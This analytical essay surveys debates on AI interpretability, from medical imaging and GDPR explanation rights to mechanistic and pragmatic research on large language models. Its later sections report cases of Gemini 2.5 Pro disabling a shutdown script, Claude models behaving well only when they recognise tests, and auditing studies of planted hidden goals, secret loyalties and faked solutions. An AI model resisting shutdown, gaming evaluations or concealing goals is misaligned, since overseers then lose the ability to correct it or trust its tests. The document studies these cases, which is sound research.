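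Grote prefers to build models that people can understand, and he distinguishes a strong and a moderate version of this approach. The strong version uses a decision tree or a regression. Grote doubts that this will work for medical images, where neural networks have been far more accurate. The moderate version is a neural network with some interpretable parts. In a 2021 study by Barnett and colleagues, radiologists marked the edges of masses on a subset of mammograms, and the network learned typical patterns from the marks. Given a new image, it highlights the relevant region and compares it with those patterns. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91.

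The study doesn't show that the network performs as well as it would have without the interpretability constraint. Grote notes that this comparison is unclear, and that nobody has yet tested whether the network leads doctors to make fewer errors. Its interpretability is also limited. A doctor can see why the network classified one mass as suspicious, but nobody can grasp the whole function from pixels to classifications. In Räz's sense, the moderate version gives up most of what makes a small tree interpretable, and Grote himself sees no clear line between building an explanation into a network and adding one afterwards.

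Grote treats whether interpretability reduces accuracy as an empirical question, and the answer could change as networks improve. If there is a real loss, Grote would choose a model with more modest but predictable performance over one that does very well under some conditions and can fail badly under others. London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients die of missed diagnoses. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a diagnosis helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it, so a less accurate system that they can interpret may sometimes lead to better health than a more accurate one that they can't.

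Both sides of this exchange accept London's standard, the patient's health. A trial could therefore settle the dispute case by case, by giving one group of doctors the accurate opaque model and another the interpretable one and comparing how their patients fare. Grote's defence would then hold only where patients do better with the interpretable model. This fits Krishnan's position, because a hospital that ran the trial would be choosing the model for its results.

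### How far do the replies to Krishnan reach?

Beisbart and Räz reply to Krishnan more directly. They suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself because it is tied to understanding, which is often counted among the ultimate goals of science. But they acknowledge that scientists want to understand only phenomena they find worth studying, such as tumours. A loan model that a bank will replace next year is hardly one of those. If a model is only a way to understand tumours, its interpretability is again a means, and Sullivan, as noted at the start, denies that scientists need much of it for that purpose. The reply therefore applies at most to models that are interesting in their own right. These may include large language models, and AI developers disagree about how fully to understand those.

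Beisbart and Räz also suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. Someone who wants only a bicycle may be able to borrow one from a neighbour, but people still want money because they don't know what they will need next. Similarly, a test for discrimination by birthplace will find only that fault, while someone who reads a model may notice a fault that nobody had thought to test for. The researchers who turned down a more accurate neural network for pneumonia were worried about faults of this kind.

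This is the best reply to Krishnan's second argument, since people can't directly pursue a goal nobody has thought of yet. But its strength depends on people noticing faults when they see them, and the data scientists Kaur and colleagues observed often did not.

The comparison with money also fits badly with pluralism. Money is useful for everything because any shop will take the same notes. But if people reach understanding by different means for different purposes, the kind that helps an engineer may be useless to a rejected applicant. A grasp of the whole predictor function comes closest to being like money, because someone who has it can answer any question about what the model would do, but people can't grasp the whole function of a large network.

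Erasmus and colleagues accept more of Krishnan's case, calling her claim that there are other ways to solve the problems of opacity "compelling". They reply only that it doesn't make a definition pointless, especially while researchers use "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" as if they meant the same. That seems right, because even people who want interpretability only as a means need to know when they have it. Their reply answers the advice to stop looking for definitions, but it doesn't address whether interpretability is a goal in itself.

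Räz argues that the variety of ways to reach interpretability is no reason to stop striving for it as a goal in itself. He is right, since people can value health for its own sake even though there are many ways to be healthy. But variety was never Krishnan's main reason for treating interpretability as a means. Her argument would be just as good if interpretability were a single, clear property, because a clear property can still be only a means. To answer her, Räz would have to show that grasping the predictor function is valuable even when it serves no other purpose. He gives two reasons for caring about it. One is practical, since it concerns the people whom predictions affect. The other explains what understanding a model requires, not why anyone should want to understand it.

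### When the law asks for an explanation

Krishnan's argument about ends assumes that people can state what they want without mentioning explanation, but sometimes they are owed an explanation. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

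A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", but the information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, so the refusal remained unexplained. An Austrian court had already ruled that the firm owed her a better explanation, and another court had to decide what the firm must disclose. That court's expert wanted the mathematical formula, CK's value on each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex) and the ranges within which different data count the same.

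The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of this right is to let them give their point of view on the decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied, however complex the calculation is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the firm used and how it used them.

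The duty covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under a 2023 ruling a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't simply rule out access in such cases, as an Austrian provision did.

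A firm under this duty would owe CK an explanation even if it could prove that its scores are accurate and that it approves every group at the same rate. Krishnan could answer that explanation is still a means, because the law's further end is to let people challenge decisions. Beisbart and Räz similarly observe that people affected by a decision want the reasons that justify it more than a scientific explanation of it. But explanation has no full substitute as a means to this end. The GDPR also lets people ask for a human to intervene, and a second opinion may well correct a mistake, yet someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't dispute them. Disputing those reasons is part of the end here, so nobody can describe the end fully without something like explanation.

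That supports a duty to explain decisions, which is much weaker than a duty to use interpretable models. A firm can find out what would have changed the result for one customer by rerunning its model with different data, even if the model is a neural network that nobody understands. An authority that doubts the answer can check it in the same way. A firm with a perfectly readable formula may still fail in its duty if the formula is complex and the firm only sends the customer a copy. The Court requires a local explanation that depends on the person who receives it, while functional interpretability is global.

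The first lender shows how much the two can differ. An applicant from the district who earns 30,000 scores 20, and the lender refuses her. It can tell her that it used her income and her address, and that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 or a home outside the district. This explanation is concise and accurate, and it gives her good grounds for asking why her address should count. But she still has no way of knowing that the lender approves 54 of every 100 applicants born in the country and 36 of every 100 born abroad.

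## Should AI developers try to understand their models in full?

An applicant who asks why a bank refused her needs an explanation of one decision. Developers of large language models do not know in advance which of a model's decisions will matter, because the same model may write software, advise patients and run tasks unsupervised. Some researchers therefore want to understand these models completely, down to the parts and steps behind each output. Others think this is impossible or a poor use of effort, and would rather pick a specific problem and solve it with whatever methods work. The two camps have argued publicly since the spring of 2025.

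### Is a large model too big to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that researchers who try to explain networks part by part have chosen the wrong level. They described large networks as complex systems like the weather, where huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no single part shows, and which meteorologists study without following every molecule of air.

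Another argument against trying to understand models in full is their size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A summary also leaves out the odd cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

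The argument about size works against a short explanation of everything a model does. It doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour, or a very long explanation that people consult a little at a time, as engineers do with aircraft manuals. The point about odd cases is harder to answer, because someone checking a model for hidden faults is looking for the cases that a summary leaves out.

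Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the returns on more than a decade of research have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, for example, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but did not find it in a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a team at DeepMind spent months locating the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

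Potts replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field has produced useful results. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for tracing a network's decisions to find a better image classifier. But this improved accuracy, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are mainly concerned with safety. Their complaint that neurons respond to unrelated things has become less convincing, given what Cammarata and Anthropic reported about neurons in the autumn of 2026.

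They still want researchers to look inside models, and they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to detect or change traits such as honesty.

### Plain probes against readable features

The latest disappointment on their list is a test of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into nameable features, that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2025. The researchers wanted a task they could describe "without making any reference to interpretability", and chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model.

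The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a linear model that uses the network's activity at one layer to decide whether to flag a request. People can't interpret its inputs. Smith and colleagues compared it with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected these sparser probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts is less likely to fit coincidences in the training data.

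They trained the probes on 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with other jailbreaks and disguises. The scores are AUCs, so a perfect score is 1.

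| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training requests | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the activity as the autoencoder rebuilds it | 0.002 below the linear probe | 0.048 below the linear probe |

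The last row suggests that the autoencoder loses some of the network's information about harm. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations helped the single-feature probes but closed only about half the gap.

Grote hoped that knowing what a medical model relies on would help developers build one that works in new hospitals. In Smith and colleagues' test, the more readable detector did worse in the new setting. They warn against reading too much into this, since "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy idea that no small set of concepts captures, and another task might have suited the tool better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simple methods matched autoencoders on several tasks. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, objects that such tests may underrate autoencoders because they mostly use clean labels and test data much like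 the training data. The point about test data doesn't apply to Smith and colleagues, who changed the data on purpose.

The autoencoder did reveal a flaw in the training data that nobody had been looking for. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a feature for question marks was one of those that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Smith and colleagues cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. Beisbart and Räz had this kind of benefit in mind when they compared interpretability to money, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by simpler means.

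### Starting from the task

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. By 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this was probably dead, according to a summary of an interview by Robert Wiblin. In December the team proposed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should instead start from a goal that would help make very capable AI safe, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

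The team's main example is work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the developers intend) and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Lindsey's group compared the network's activity on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction representing "this is a test", and subtracted it while the model worked. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one pair of prompts, despite years of investment.

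In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning and suspected a conflict between the instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. They changed the prompt to state that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied, so they did not need to examine the network's internals.

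This is close to Krishnan's advice to start from the ends. Like her, the team expects people attached to one method to overlook easier ones, such as the one used in the shutdown case. But one of the ends in that case was to find out why the model had disabled the script, which is hard to describe without mentioning explanation. The team even counts some tests of understanding as proper tasks, such as asking researchers to discover a goal that someone else has hidden in a model. So the pragmatists have given up on complete understanding but still want partial understanding.

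The pragmatists are pluralists about tools. They use prompts, probes, steering and autoencoders, hold that every one of these can mislead, and trust conclusions that several kinds of evidence support. Kästner and Crook recommended a similar approach. Räz's pluralism is much less closely related, because it concerns the different ways people come to grasp a function. Lindsey's group changed what Claude did while understanding very little of how it worked, and the pragmatists count this in the method's favour.

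The team acknowledges that judging tools by tasks has a known weakness. A lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss every competent liar. The team's main example also didn't follow the team's own method. Lindsey's group began by asking what would happen if they steered the model towards believing that it was in real use. Lindsey considers fixed tasks helpful as a final check but not as a guide along the way.

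### The case for aiming higher

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for ambitious interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that testing behaviour cannot settle whether a model deceives people, since a deceptive model would behave well in the test. He compares such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists. He wants something like an MRI scan for models that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, and would bet on having one within 5–10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

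A scan of this kind gives less than full understanding. Doctors find tumours without knowing what every cell does, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI shows which regions are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

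Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse networks, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal reply to the pragmatists. Gao gives two reasons. The first is that it is hard to tell from outside whether a model is scheming. Gao compares trying to do so to fixing a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger that shows the program's state can expose several wrong assumptions at once. The second is that future models will differ from today's. People who fix broken software by switching settings until it works have no idea when it will break again, and Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point.

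Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers can replace a feature's activity with what their description of it predicts, or remove everything outside a circuit, and see how much worse the network performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 for completing a sentence with the right name had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. The sparse networks do tasks of similar difficulty with about six channels and neurons. But Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing networks, and the next target is a readable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

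Readers pressed Gao on what "full understanding" means. One argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that someone who instead looks up whatever a question requires must still rule out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. The reader added that if a good but uncertain answer is enough, the goal becomes similar to the pragmatists'. Gao concedes that there is no watertight definition, and I think the objection succeeds against the word "full". It doesn't undermine Gao's comparison with the debugger, because a debugger helps programmers who don't know the whole program.

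Another reader asked whether researchers might be able to explain a model on each small region of its inputs and yet have no explanation that covers every region. Nobody in the thread answered, but the possibility is important for pluralists. People can grasp a small decision tree as a whole because it divides its inputs into regions in a simple way. A language model might behave simply within each region, but there might be no simple way to describe how its inputs divide into those regions.

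In *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, Vaintrob says that understanding AI completely, down to the neurons, is neither likely nor desirable. Vaintrob still defends interpretability research against three general arguments.

One objection to seeking full understanding comes from cryptography, which implies that a network could in principle hide a deception that no method could find. Vaintrob accepts this but replies that networks acquire their behaviour through training, which can produce only a much narrower range of behaviours than is possible. Similarly, engineers prove things about programs that matter, even though nobody can do so for arbitrary programs.

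Another objection is that listing everything a network does would take too much work. Vaintrob answers that many systems separate into levels. An engineer can work out from a bridge's rods and joints whether it will stand, without tracking vibrations in the metal's crystals. Deception is a high-level behaviour, so if networks separate into levels, checking for it at each word might require looking at only a few things. Vaintrob's answer also applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who use the weather to make nearly the same point about levels.

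Vaintrob is most sympathetic to the argument that the research will come too late, and claims only that it might not. Vaintrob considers none of these hopeful scenarios certain, or even more likely than not. They are enough to justify doing some of this research, which hardly anyone in the dispute denies.

### Searching for hidden goals

Amodei pointed to an experiment as a first sign that interpretability was useful in practice. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only question the model. Amodei says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But there were only four teams, and the successful ones had the training data as well as the weights, so nobody can tell how much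 of their success came from looking inside the network.

Later experiments replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search as often as researchers like. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. In each condition, an agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

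| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many openings for raw text, which the target completes | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many chats, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many first lines for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most effective tools work from outside the model. Tools that read or change its activity helped a little with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%, but did harm with the hardest. Steering towards honesty led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these. Agents also failed to follow up good clues. For example, a sparse autoencoder showed features for programming problems and their test data, but agents didn't guess that the model was faking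 solutions.

A behaviour that researchers have planted may differ from one that a model picked up by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that returns random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. They collected many such experiments and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the conversation, and others could also use a tool that reads the network's activity.

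None of the three tools helped, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, which describe a network's activity in words. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools probably failed because they showed what was active in the network but not what caused what. For changes that mattered, the output of the natural language autoencoders stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

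This test measures correct what-if inferences, which Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account requires for understanding, and by that standard the tools added no understanding. But the agents could not experiment on the network's activity, as Lindsey's group did to get its result, because that would have come too close to looking up the answer. The predictors were also AI systems, and people might have used the same information differently.

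Whether looking inside a model helps can depend on the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models for medical use with planted biases, which an AI agent had to find. Three tools that use the network's activity helped the agent when the bias concerned race, but steering made it worse at finding a bias concerning age.

### What looking inside added in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's tools regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment active inside the network while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of them. This supports Amodei's main argument, because someone who read only the written reasoning would have missed those signs.

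The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, uses such tools routinely. An AI investigator equipped with them reviewed each transcript of Anthropic's automated tests, and a second model scored the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation internally as a test and to let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema 2026) objects that the card hardly says how this changes the model's behaviour, or even whether it gets better or worse. For Sonnet 4.5, the jump from 0% to 8% had answered that question. Without such an answer, a high score is a reason to distrust the tests, but people can't tell by how much.

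Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists interpretability as one of several sources of evidence, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and testing by outsiders. So the company whose head called for a brain scan of AI models now uses interpretability much as the pragmatists recommend. With 2027 weeks away, interpretability is still a long way from detecting most problems by itself.

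### Facts and aims

Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can find out whether circuits in large networks are as readable as those in small sparse ones, whether networks separate into levels as bridges do, and whether auditors find more when they can look inside a model. So far, the experiments on auditing favour the pragmatists on most tasks, and the system cards show that signs inside a model sometimes reveal what its words leave out. Whether today's methods will keep working on future models is also a factual question, but nobody can answer it until those models exist.

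People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether to pursue full understanding. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, since very capable AI may arrive by then. Gao thinks full understanding may prove impossible but would try anyway because success would be so valuable. Both positions can be reasonable, and Nanda's team calls the ambitious programme one bet among several. They disagree more sharply about how to judge its progress. Nanda's team wants to see it outperform other methods on useful tasks, while Gao thinks stricter tests of the explanations themselves are a good enough guide.

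Few of these writers value understanding for its own sake. Gao wants it for debugging, and Vaintrob defends it as a way to catch deception. Krishnan could accept both arguments, since they treat understanding as a means. Amodei comes closest to valuing it for itself. Most of his essay is about preventing harm, but it ends with the claim that "we deserve to understand our own creations" before they transform our lives. If people deserve that, a perfectly reliable test for deception would not be enough.
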